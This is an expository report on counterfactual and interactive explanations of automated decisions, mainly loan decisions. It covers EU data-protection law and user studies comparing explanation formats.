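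Finding out how a change would affect a customer's behaviour takes different evidence from finding out how it would affect a model's decision. Suppose a bank wants to know whether helping customers pay off debts would make them more likely to repay a loan. It can't observe the same customer both with and without the help, so it has to compare groups and make assumptions about how they differ. To find out how low an applicant's debt would have had to be for approval, the bank only has to run its model with different debt amounts. That answer is exact about the lender's decision, but it doesn't show whether the applicant would repay.

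Shmueli and colleagues describe these explanations as based on correlation. That is right about the world, since the model learned from patterns in past loans that may not reflect causes, but not about how the model calculates its output. Karimi and colleagues suggest calling these explanations "contrastive" instead, a term that fits Miller's account of everyday explanation and implies less about the world.

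### The applicant's life and the lender's model

A lender's letter covers only the loan. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone about to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current job just because the letter recommends more years of employment. Another applicant might prefer to raise their income, even if reducing debt is easier, because the money would also improve other parts of their life.

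Whether the advice works also depends on the model. Paying off 2 thousand could take a year, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter's team wanted the law to treat an explanation as a promise, so that the lender would have to approve anyone who made the recommended change. Even if the model never changes, going beyond the recommended change can hurt an applicant. The model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long would be worse off. The lender's formula avoids this problem because more years never lower the score.

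Most counterfactual methods also assume that the only outcomes are approval and refusal, but lenders also set interest rates. A letter explaining a refusal may describe how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that a cheaper one was attainable. Whoever writes the letter chooses the target outcome, and could pick the loan that earns the lender the most.

Legal wording leaves lenders similar freedom. Regulation B requires US creditors to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and its official commentary lets them find those reasons by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average. By that method, the main reason for this refusal is income, on which the applicant lost 10 points. A counterfactual explanation in raw units would name debt instead. Both letters would be accurate, but the first would name the factor that counted most against the applicant, and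 the second the factor that was closest to being good enough. Barocas and colleagues warn that if a decision depended largely on something the applicant can't change, a letter giving only the easiest change would hide that.

### Which changes applicants prefer

Researchers usually judge counterfactual methods by distance and by the number of features changed, without asking whether people would choose the changes. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study that asked this. In it, 20 online workers looked at 20 invented loan refusals, each with two alternative changes that would have led to approval. One change was nearer by ordinary scaled distance, and the other was nearer when the researchers weighted each feature by how difficult they thought it was to change.

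Participants chose the ordinary nearest change about 64% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The researchers' weights made the predictions worse, because participants disagreed with the weights and with one another. One participant would rather have moved from a private employer to a government one than borrowed less.

The main study had 41 participants, each interviewed twice for about an hour. In the first interview, they chose between pairs of changes for 25 refusals, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how difficult each person found it to change each feature. In the second, participants chose between new pairs, each containing the ordinary nearest change and one that was nearer when the features were weighted by that person's estimated difficulties. They chose the personalised change 80% of the time. Many also had firm limits on how much they could change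 a feature. One said they could not realistically raise their income by more than 20%, because they would have to change jobs.

Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and the weights into a model of how people choose. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, but they tested it on the same interviews they had used to develop it. Participants were only imagining themselves as loan applicants, and the researchers recruited some of them through student mailing lists. The study is better evidence that people differ than that this model describes how they choose.

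A lender could respond by asking applicants about their circumstances before writing to them. People can state their own limits fairly easily, but estimating the personal weights took an interview. Barocas and colleagues add that good advice might require knowledge of an applicant's health, family and plans, which most people would not want a lender to have. They call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's lives to give them more control.

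### What European data-protection law requires

Wachter and colleagues proposed their method with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in mind. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. These include at least the decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

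In 2017 it was unclear what this information had to include. The regulation mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in its preamble, which is not binding, and Wachter and colleagues concluded that no binding right to an explanation existed. They presented counterfactual explanations as something companies could offer anyway, without disclosing trade secrets.

A dispute over a mobile phone contract has since changed the legal position. An Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, the agency gave her information indicating that her credit standing was very good, and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula,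 her value for each factor and other people's scores for comparison.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The purpose is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. The complexity of its system does not excuse it from this duty.

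For credit profiles like this one, the Court came close to the 2017 proposal by saying that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This allows a national court to accept such an explanation but does not require companies to give one.

A single nearest change might not satisfy the law either. If the lender writes only that an income of 34 would have been enough, the applicant doesn't learn that the lender also used years in the job and debt. A letter that gave all three changes and stated that the lender considered nothing else would fit the judgment much better.

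The customer also needed a way to check what the agency had told her. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who advised the Court before it ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, agreed that companies need not disclose their algorithms to the people they assess. But he wanted the information to be complete enough for a person to verify that the stated method leads to the result. The Court's answer does not repeat that test, although it requires the agency to explain how it arrived at the profile it actually used.

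Companies can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that they must then give the disputed information to a regulator or a court. The regulator or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

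## What changes when people can put their own what-if questions?

The refused applicant would learn from a letter listing all three single changes that an income of 34, 6⅔ years in the job or a debt of 3 would have been enough. Suppose the applicant can repay only 1 thousand and none of these suggestions helps. If the lender's website lets applicants enter altered figures, the applicant can try a debt of 4, which gives a score of 56, still a refusal. They can then ask what else they would need, and learn that an income of 32 is enough with that debt, because 64 + 12 − 16 = 60.

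The limit of 1 thousand came from the applicant, and the lender couldn't have known about it when it wrote the letter. A long list of suggestions might have happened to include a debt of 4 with an income of 32, but the lender would have had no reason to pick out that pair.

Applicants can also use what they know about their own lives. If the extra income would mean changing jobs, this applicant can also set years in the job to 0. The score is then 48, and by asking another question the applicant can find that the new job would have to pay 38. The lender doesn't need a causal model, because the applicant has worked out which figures would change together. This also eases the autonomy paradox that Barocas and colleagues describe, since applicants can take their health or family into account without telling the lender about them. But a lender that records the questions could still learn something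 from them.

### Interactivity has no agreed definition

In this report, interactivity means that people can ask their own what-if questions, but researchers use the word for many other things. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, find no unified definition in research on how people use AI and its explanations. Some work treats interactivity as communication between a person and a computer, and more recent work stresses control. Kölmel and colleagues also count explanations that researchers call "adaptive", "personalized" or "customized" as forms of interactivity.

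In their own experiment, interactivity has a narrower meaning, which is control over the settings used to generate counterfactual explanations, such as how much each feature matters and which features the system must leave alone. By that standard, asking about a debt of 4 would not count, because it changes only the input, but asking what else is needed would, because it rules out any further change to debt.

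In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) also exclude much of what other people call interactive. They write that "the system is interactive but the explanation is not" when users can zoom in on a chart or switch between explanation methods but can't influence what the explanations contain.

*Interactive machine learning* differs from asking what-if questions because people help build the model. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, a program that sorts email into categories such as work and personal. EluciDebug shows users which words it relies on and how much weight each one has. Users can raise or lower these weights to change how the program sorts their email. Similarly, an analyst at the lender who thinks debt counts too heavily could change its weight from −4 to −3, and the refused applicant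 would then score 57. An applicant who asks about a debt of 4 finds out what the existing formula does but doesn't change it.

### Choosing, changing and conversing

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviews 48 studies in which people tried interactive explanations, and divides the techniques into three groups. With *selective* techniques, people choose what the system shows them, such as the details behind one factor in a refusal. With *mutable* techniques, they change the inputs or the settings that generate explanations. With *dialogic* techniques, they talk with the system and can ask "and with a debt of 3?" without repeating everything else.

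These groups can overlap, since people can use a conversation to select information or to change an input. For the applicant, the important difference is whether the system calculates something new. When the applicant enters a debt of 4, the model makes a prediction that may never have been requested before. Opening another panel only shows what the designers prepared.

### Seven follow-up actions

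Software with what-if questions existed well before the recent interest in interactive explanations. Laksa, Lim and Dey's availability app, already had an editable list of inputs in 2011. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, set out a broader plan. Because users can't tell what a simplified explanation leaves out, Weld and Bansal want to let them keep asking until they are satisfied. After an initial explanation, a user should be able to:

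- ask why the system did not give some other particular output
- ask for more detail, perhaps about only one group of cases
- ask for the rationale, which the system might provide by showing the training examples that most influenced the result
- ask for the smallest changes to certain features that would lead to a different output
- add or remove a feature in the explanation
- change the input and see what happens to the prediction and the explanation
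- correct the model.

The last action is interactive machine learning, and the others leave the model as it is.

Weld and Bansal illustrate the plan with an imagined conversation about a program that tells dogs from fish. The program correctly labels a photograph as a fish, but its explanation makes the user worry that the program is relying on the background. The user looks at the most influential training images, then removes the photograph's background and resubmits it. This last step is the most informative because it tests whether the background matters, which the explanation could only suggest.

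Asking until satisfied is a weak safeguard, however, because people who overestimate their understanding may stop too soon.

### Glass-Box: questions to a decision tree

Sokol and Flach built Glass-Box, a voice assistant that explains loan decisions, and demonstrated it at a 2018 AI conference and a public research festival. Each visitor played one of ten fictional applicants and spoke or typed their questions. A decision tree trained on German credit records made the decisions.

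Glass-Box accepts four main kinds of question. "Why?" gets the shortest counterfactual explanation. "Why despite?" gets one that leaves out the features the user names, and "Why given?" gets one that includes them. Users who ask "What if?" specify the change themselves, and Glass-Box gives the resulting decision.

The lender's earlier rule list, redrawn as a decision tree, is an example. If the refused applicant asks "Why?", the answer is that an income of 34 would have led to approval. If they ask "Why despite income?", the answer is the other route to approval, which requires 6 years in the job and a debt under 3. If they ask "What if I had 6 years in the job?", the answer is another refusal, because their debt is still 5.

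To find a counterfactual, Glass-Box compares the end of the applicant's path through the tree with every ending that has the opposite outcome, and picks the one that requires the fewest changes. When the user repeats the question, it offers the next shortest explanation, until none are left. The answers are accurate because they come directly from the tree that makes the decisions. To explain a neural network, a similar system would have to rely on a simpler model that imitates the network, and its answers could be wrong.

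Six experts and 11 festival visitors gave informal feedback. Many were satisfied with the explanations and said the personalised ones gave them the information they wanted. The most common worry was that people couldn't argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong. A what-if question can help someone find grounds for a complaint, but a person still has to consider the complaint.

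### The What-If Tool: editing a record

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google program that works with almost any model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The user selects a record, edits one or more values and runs the model again. The tool then shows the new score and how much it has changed.

The user can also ask for the most similar record with a different prediction. To measure similarity, the tool divides the difference in each numerical feature by that feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values vary. It handles categories such as occupation separately, then combines the differences into one distance. The lender's applicant would see the figures of an actual person whom the model approves, rather than the altered file that Wachter's method creates. These figures are sure to be possible together, though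 they may differ from the applicant's in several ways at once.

In the main example, a neural network predicts whether people earn at least $50,000 a year. One person has capital gains of $3,411 and a high-income score of 0.336. Raising the gains to $20,000 raises the score to 0.991. A user who tried only this edit might wrongly conclude that larger gains always raise the score. The most similar person with a high-income prediction has no capital gains, and a chart of scores across the whole range shows that the network associates both zero and large gains with high income, and small gains with low income.

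Asking what-if questions can also reveal faults that other checks miss. A researcher at a large technology company edited individual records to see how a model already in use responded, then looked at the charts. One feature that should have mattered had no effect on any record the researcher looked at. A programming error had kept the feature from reaching the model, and nobody had noticed for some time.

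The developers originally intended the tool for journalists, activists and civil society groups as well. But users need a trained model and a dataset, so in practice it served people with some experience of machine learning. The refused applicant has neither a model nor a dataset, and could ask what-if questions only if the lender provided a way to do so.

### TalkToModel: questions in ordinary language

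Someone using a tool like this also has to know which analysis to run. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, tried to remove that obstacle with a system that accepts typed questions. It answers in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a command from a fixed set, such as "select patients over 30, increase body mass index by 10, predict".
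2. The system carries out the command on the model being explained.
3. It inserts the results into a prewritten sentence.

The language model therefore never makes up an answer. In one example, a user asks about patients over 30. The system replies that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of them, and for 69.9% if their body mass index rises by 10. The second figure comes from altering the patients' records, not from observing patients who gained weight.

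When a user asks which features matter, the system tests several versions of LIME and SHAP and chooses the one whose top-ranked features affect the prediction most when altered. It uses DiCE to generate counterfactual explanations. The developers compared the system's commands with the question bank by Liao and colleagues, leaving out questions about social context, and found that the commands covered 30 of the remaining 31 questions.

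The translation step can still go wrong. On test questions about three datasets, the best language model produced exactly the right command 64–77% of the time, but only 24–51% of the time when the command had a structure it had not seen in training. Newer language models would probably do better, but mistranslations are hard to notice because the user gets a correct answer to a different question. TalkToModel reduces this risk by restating the question in its reply, for example "on data with age greater than 30".

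The refused applicant could ask TalkToModel about a debt of 4, but asking what to change besides the debt might not work. The published command for counterfactuals doesn't let users choose features to hold constant, so the system might suggest lowering the debt further. A developer could add this option, which DiCE already has.

### Many names for a few kinds of analysis

*PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined what-if analysis in 141 publications from 2014 to 2024, excluding seven surveys and studying the other 134 in detail. The publications used many terms, including "sensitivity analysis", "scenario modeling", "inverse modeling" and "counterfactual analysis". *PRAXA* broke each system down into its data, its model, and the steps that users and software take, and found that five kinds of analysis covered the whole collection.

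| Kind of analysis | Share of publications | A question about the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs and rerun the model | 49% | What would I score with a debt of 4? |
| Change the model's settings and rerun it | 19% | What would I score if debt counted for less? |
| Set a goal and search for inputs that meet it | 17% | With a debt of 4, what income would be enough? |
| Rank the features or change their importance | 19% | Which feature matters most? |
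| Compare several scenarios | 19% | How does repaying debt compare with earning more? |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some publications included more than one kind.

Most systems supported only a single step, in which the user takes one action and the system responds once. The applicant's conversation has two steps, because the debt of 4 from the first question becomes a condition of the search in the second. Gathani and colleagues found no system in their collection that linked these two kinds of analysis, so users had to carry results from one to the other by hand. This is a minor nuisance with three features but would be a serious obstacle with 500.

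The collection came from research on visualisation and human-computer interaction, so the finding may not hold elsewhere. For example, Glass-Box lets users ask a what-if question about a counterfactual it has just offered, which links a search to a new prediction. Gathani and colleagues suggest that single-step systems may be common partly because they are easier to test. Checking whether someone understood the effect of one change is simpler than judging a series of questions with many possible endings.

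### A third property or a way of delivering explanations?

Interactivity may be a separate property from interpretability and explainability, or just a way of delivering explanations. The systems described above give some support to the second view. TalkToModel answers questions with LIME, SHAP and DiCE, which could also produce a printed report. Weld and Bansal likewise present follow-up questions as a way to improve explanations.

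Kölmel and colleagues add that many experiments comparing interactive with fixed explanations also gave the interactive group more information. Any benefit might have come from that extra information, which a longer fixed explanation could also have provided. In their own experiment, which gave every group equivalent information, people who controlled the settings for generating counterfactuals understood the model no better than the others. The experiment did not test whether being free to ask about any input helps.

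The review *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (2024) argues that research on how people work with AI has focused too much on explanations. It calls for studying interaction as a subject of its own and examines ways to give users a more active role.

The lender's case also suggests that interactivity is separate from interpretability and explainability. Two lenders could use the same formula and send the same letter, while only one lets applicants try other figures. Their models would be equally interpretable and their letters equally good explanations, but only that lender's applicants could find out the result for an income of 32 and a debt of 4. A lender could also let applicants run a neural network on any input, which would make the system highly interactive even if nobody outside the company knew how it worked.

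Interactivity is therefore best understood as a property of people's access to a model, not of the model itself. Even if the answers are of familiar kinds, it matters who chooses the questions, because a lender that provides only fixed explanations decides which alternatives its applicants hear about. A rule requiring clear explanations would not guarantee that applicants can explore other alternatives, so a regulator that wants this has to require it separately.

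### Knowing what to ask

People can't ask about a feature they don't know exists. If the lender's website had only a box for typed questions, an applicant might never ask about years in the job, but a letter could mention it. A form that lists every feature solves this problem for three features but not for 500.

Even with a complete list, people need some idea of what to test. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that users may need hypotheses about the features or the model before they can use the controls well. They also point out that learning the controls takes attention away from understanding the model. Experts often start with a hypothesis, like the researcher who checked whether each feature had the expected effect. An applicant who has just been refused may not have one, and could do better with a fixed explanation first and the chance to ask questions afterwards.

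### Drawing conclusions from a few answers

Each query tests a single input, but people easily generalize too far from the answer. Sokol and Flach saw Glass-Box users apply an explanation of one case to similar cases, where it was not guaranteed to hold.

Such mistakes can lead people to repay debt and still be refused. Suppose the lender again subtracts 6 extra points from anyone who owes at least 5 thousand and has been in their job for less than 5 years. The applicant now starts at 46. They ask about a debt of 4 thousand and get 56, because the lower debt adds 4 points and removes the 6-point penalty. They might conclude that each thousand of debt is worth 10 points, and that repaying another 0.4 thousand would bring them to 60. But a debt of 3.6 thousand gives only 57.6, and the lender would refuse them again.

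Both answers the applicant used were correct, but asking about 3.6 before repaying anything would have exposed the mistake, so people should check the exact change they plan to make. Understanding the model as a whole takes far more queries. Even if each of 500 features had only two possible values, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰ possible files, more than anyone could test.

### Copying and gaming the model

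Queries can reveal a secret model, just as a long list of counterfactual explanations can. If the lender's website shows scores, four queries are enough to copy the formula. The applicant's own figures give 52. Adding 1 to income gives 54, adding 1 to years in the job gives 55, and adding 1 to debt gives 48. Anyone who guesses that the score is a weighted sum can subtract 52 from each of these to get the weights 2, 3 and −4, and then work out that there is no constant term.

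Copying the model takes longer if the website shows only approval or refusal. Someone could find the income at which the answer changes by repeatedly halving the range it might lie in. If that range is initially 30 to 50, eight queries would locate the income to within 0.1. Each Glass-Box explanation reveals more. For example, "had you been older than 25" reveals an exact threshold in the decision tree, and Sokol and Flach warn that enough of these explanations would let someone reconstruct the whole tree.

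Someone who knows the thresholds can also game the model. An applicant who repays debt to reach 60 points does what the lender wants, but one who falsely reports an income of 34 uses the same kind of information to deceive the lender. The lender can reduce this risk by checking payslips, without hiding anything from honest applicants.

Sokol and Flach suggest limiting how many queries untrusted users can make, adding random noise to the thresholds, or replacing numbers with phrases such as "slightly older". The last two would make the answers less useful to the refused applicant, who needs to know whether repaying exactly 1 thousand is enough. A limit of, say, 20 queries a day would be enough for most applicants, but it would only slow down someone trying to copy a model as simple as the lender's. An auditor comparing thousands of files would need a much higher limit, which the lender could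 allow under a confidentiality agreement.

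## Which kinds of answer help lay people understand a model?

Researchers have invented many more ways to explain models than they have tested on people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21% of which included any user testing. In a typical experiment, researchers give different groups of people different explanations of the same model, then compare what the groups have understood. The results depend partly on what the researchers count as understanding.

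### Four measures of understanding

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, adapted a definition from Weld and Bansal. People understand an algorithm if they can see which inputs drive it and can predict how a change of input would alter the output. The team turned this into three types of test question about a model for university admissions. For the lender's model, the questions might be:

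- Does a longer time in the job raise the score, lower it or make no difference?
- Would the lender approve someone with an income of 33, 2 years in the job and a debt of 2?
- Would the refused applicant do better to earn 3 thousand more or to owe 2 thousand less?

These questions test whether people can identify the features that matter, predict the output for a new case, and predict which change would reverse a decision. The fourth common measure is self-report. Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I understand the admission algorithm".

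Someone can do well on one measure and badly on another. An observer who thinks the lender approves anyone with an income of at least 34 would correctly predict the decisions for both the refused applicant and the average one, but would wrongly conclude that repaying debt can't help. Another might correctly name all three features but get borderline cases wrong because they don't know how much each counts. Questions about changes also seem harder. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people were slower and less accurate at judging whether an altered input would change a recommendation than at predicting the recommendation itself.

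People can also answer correctly without learning anything from the explanation. For example, almost anyone would guess that a higher income helps a loan application. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of some attributes, so that people could work out their effects only from the model's behaviour.

Self-report is the easiest measure to collect but the least reliable guide to the other measures. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. Participants who received rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative reported a better understanding of the app than those who received no explanation. However, they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

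### Causes and counterfactuals

An early experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared explanations that answered different questions. More than 200 people saw examples of a context-aware system at work, with various explanations, and then took a test on how it behaved. Explanations of why the system had acted as it did led to better understanding and more trust. People who were told why it had not done something else understood it less well, though they still performed adequately. According to Warren and colleagues, what-if explanations did not do appreciably better than the other types.

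Counterfactuals may help because they make people consider two possibilities. To understand "with a debt of 3, you would have got the loan", the applicant has to think of both the refusal and the approval, while "you were refused because of your debt" requires only the refusal. Warren and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people looked at several pictures when they heard a counterfactual but only one when they heard a causal statement. Thinking about both possibilities takes more effort, but it might also help people work out what made the difference.

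Warren and colleagues tested this with 127 people recruited online. Participants tried a fictional app called SafeLimit, which judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach.

Each participant judged 40 cases and saw the app's decision after each one. One group also received a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. Another group received a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units. A control group saw only the decision. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

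| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction, out of 40 | Trust, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy over no explanation by only 4.6 percentage points, or fewer than four answers in 80. This difference is a little over half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely participants' scores vary. The paper gives an effect size of 0.22, which doesn't fit its own averages and standard deviations. The causal group's accuracy was not reliably different from either other group's. None of the groups did very well, given that guessing between "over" and "under" would be right half the time.

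The two kinds of explanation differed much more in how people felt about them. The counterfactual group was 0.76 standard deviations more satisfied than the causal group and 0.88 standard deviations more trusting. A company that wanted satisfied customers would have good reason to pick counterfactuals, but it couldn't conclude that its customers understood the model better.

Even the small gain in accuracy may not come from the counterfactual form. Learning that John is over the limit because he drank 4 units doesn't show where the limit is, while the counterfactual adds that 3 units would have been low enough. The counterfactual group therefore got an extra fact about the model with every case. A causal explanation that included the threshold might have worked just as well.

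### Features with two values and features with many

Warren and colleagues also compared *categorical* features, which sort people into groups, with *continuous* ones, which can take any value in a range. In the second set of cases, participants were more accurate when a question asked them to consider gender or stomach fullness than when it asked about weight or drinking time. They had improved on both categorical features since the first set, by 0.50 and 0.39 standard deviations, but not on any of the continuous ones.

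This happened regardless of which explanation people received, so practice seems to account for it. One likely reason is that gender and stomach fullness had only two values each, while the cases included 36 different weights and 60 drinking times. It can't be the only reason, because people also did better on gender than on stomach fullness.

Many programs that generate counterfactual explanations treat categorical and numerical features the same way. If people find categories easier to understand, the lender could tell the applicant to reduce their debt from "high" to "moderate" instead of from 5 to 3. But then the applicant would not know how much to repay. A letter could give both the category and the figure, although Warren and colleagues did not test this.

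### What people prefer in a smart home

Whether people prefer a causal or a counterfactual explanation depends on the situation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in automated homes and offices, such as a speaker that was unexpectedly playing. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. For the speaker, the causal explanation was that it was on because nobody was using a meeting room and the social room was not empty. The counterfactual was that it would be off if a meeting were going on.

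Neither causal nor counterfactual explanations were the clear favourite overall, and participants generally liked getting no explanation least. They found the wording of causal explanations much clearer, rating it 4.24 on average against 2.94 for counterfactuals, but rated the content of the two about equally. They tended to prefer counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation gave them something they could do. They preferred causal explanations under time pressure, but the scenes where causal explanations did best were also the first two, so participants may not have been used to counterfactuals yet.

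The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and did not test their understanding. The systems also followed rules written by people, not learned from data. The study is therefore only suggestive about loan decisions, where an applicant usually has time to read a letter and wants a different outcome. Participants liked counterfactuals best under those conditions.

### Ranges and multiple examples

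An ordinary counterfactual explanation gives one value for each feature it changes. The lender could instead give ranges, for example that any income from 34 to 40 would have been enough as long as the debt stayed between 4 and 5. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested whether such *interval counterfactuals* help people more.

In one study, 236 online workers estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a model that used ten features, such as living area and year of construction. One group received no explanations. The others received SHAP values, counterfactuals with single values or counterfactuals with ranges. Both types of counterfactual showed what would lower the model's estimate by €50,000.

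For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's estimate and its explanation, then guessed the true price. People who received ranges came closer than those who received no explanation, by about 0.16 on a standardised scale. SHAP values and single-value counterfactuals produced no reliable improvement. The three kinds of explanation did not differ reliably from one another, so the results don't support the paper's description of ranges as superior to the other two.

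This task is also a doubtful measure of how well people understand the model, because the model's estimate was on the screen and someone could do fairly well by copying it. The next 20 houses tested understanding more directly, because participants saw only the details of each house and had to predict the model's estimate. The groups did not differ reliably on these houses, even though everyone assigned an explanation kept seeing it after each answer.

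Finally, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to use the model's estimate or their own. The group with ranges chose the model more often than the group without explanations when all ten features were visible, but not when the researchers hid three of them. Relying on the model was usually sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so they couldn't tell whether ranges would also lead people to rely on a bad model.

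Another way to give people more information is to show them several counterfactuals. Bove's doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), describes an experiment with 109 people who knew little about AI or finance. They read about Swann, a fictional graphic designer whose loan application had failed. One group saw a single counterfactual, another saw many, and a third saw many along with tools for sorting and comparing them.

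On seven questions that all three groups could answer, people who saw one example got 4.16 right on average, those who saw many got 5.14, and those who also had comparison tools got 5.0. Seeing more examples helped, but adding the tools did not improve understanding further. Satisfaction was low in all three groups, at 2.1, 2.5 and 2.9 out of 6, and only the group with the tools was reliably more satisfied than the group with one example.

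These questions were about the explanation itself. For example, participants had to say whether the model would have approved Swann if the loan had been 10 months shorter, and they could look at the screen while answering. The results show that several examples help people understand what a counterfactual explanation means, but not that people could predict the decision for a different applicant.

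### Letting people change the inputs

A fixed list of examples contains only cases that someone else has chosen. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people learn more when they can change the inputs themselves. The 199 participants were online workers, most with little or no knowledge of algorithms. They had to work out how a model sorted applicants to a master's programme into strong or weak acceptances and rejections. The model was a weighted sum like the lender's formula, but with 15 attributes.

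People with a *static* interface could browse 20 applicants and the decisions about them. People with an *interactive* one could edit an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed. Half of each group also saw what the researchers call a "white-box" explanation, a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone then answered 12 questions of the three types described earlier.

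| Interface | Correct answers, out of 12 | Time spent, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static with chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive with chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interactivity helped people answer 2.06 more questions correctly but took them 4.75 minutes longer. Both effects look slightly smaller in the group averages, at about 1.5 to 1.8 answers and a little over 4 minutes. The higher figures appear to come from a comparison that counts the control group as static. Either way, the gain is substantial for a 12-question test, and people who could edit the inputs without seeing the chart did better than people who saw the chart but couldn't edit anything.

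The chart improved people's scores but not their self-reported understanding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may have shown people how complicated the model was, so they felt less sure of themselves even as they learned more. Interactivity increased both measures compared with the control group. None of the interfaces affected trust. Some participants said they disliked the idea of a machine making such decisions, however well they were explained, and one wanted to make their case to an admissions officer.

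Bove found almost the opposite in an experiment first published in 2022. Eighty people without expertise in AI or insurance saw explanations of how much each feature had contributed to a car insurance price, and some could also explore these explanations through an interactive display and examples. Exploration raised satisfaction from 4.11 to 4.53 out of 6, but people who could explore scored 14.68 out of 22 on the test of understanding, compared with 15.13 for those who couldn't, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

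Bove suggests that people expect so little openness from insurers that any attempt at it pleases them. This might explain the higher satisfaction, but not why understanding didn't improve. A simpler explanation is that the experiments tested different kinds of interactivity. Kölmel and colleagues describe the interactivity in Bove's study as limited to ranking and displaying relevant features, whereas Cheng's participants got new predictions for inputs they chose. Bove also tested people on the displayed explanation, for example by asking whether a feature had a positive effect on the price. People could read much of this off a fixed display, so exploration could add less.

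Bove's study found a more promising result for *contextualisation*, adding information about the model and insurance. People who received it scored 15.49 out of 22, against 14.34 for the others. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but satisfaction clearly rose. If larger studies confirm the effect, the lender might help applicants more by explaining what its figures mean than by letting them rearrange a chart.

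Understanding a model is also different from making better decisions with it. Kölmel and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2021) compared static and interactive explanations in tasks people performed with an AI's help. With interactive explanations, people and the AI together did no better than the AI alone, although people rated some of the models as more helpful. This is consistent with Cheng's result, because people have to notice when an AI is wrong to improve on its decisions, and they can know exactly how a model works without knowing the correct answer.

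### Separating control from information

Experiments like Cheng's don't separate the effect of control from the effect of information, because an applicant who tries 30 inputs on the lender's website also sees more results than one who reads a letter with three counterfactuals. Giving the second applicant a printout of the same 30 results would help to separate these effects.

Kölmel and colleagues addressed the same problem with a different design. They gave 64 students 30 minutes in a laboratory to work out which features influenced a model's decisions. The features were identified only by letters. A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related to each other but irrelevant to it. Participants could choose any of ten cases and press a button to generate ten counterfactual explanations for it, as often as they liked.

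The groups differed only in who controlled the settings for generating the explanations. Each feature had a slider that set how likely the program was to change it. At the lowest setting, the program did not change the feature. In the *fixed* group, the settings were always neutral. In the *system-randomised* group, the program picked new settings at random each time. In the *user-controlled* group, participants moved the sliders themselves.

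| Measure | Fixed | System-randomised | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-reported understanding, out of 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |

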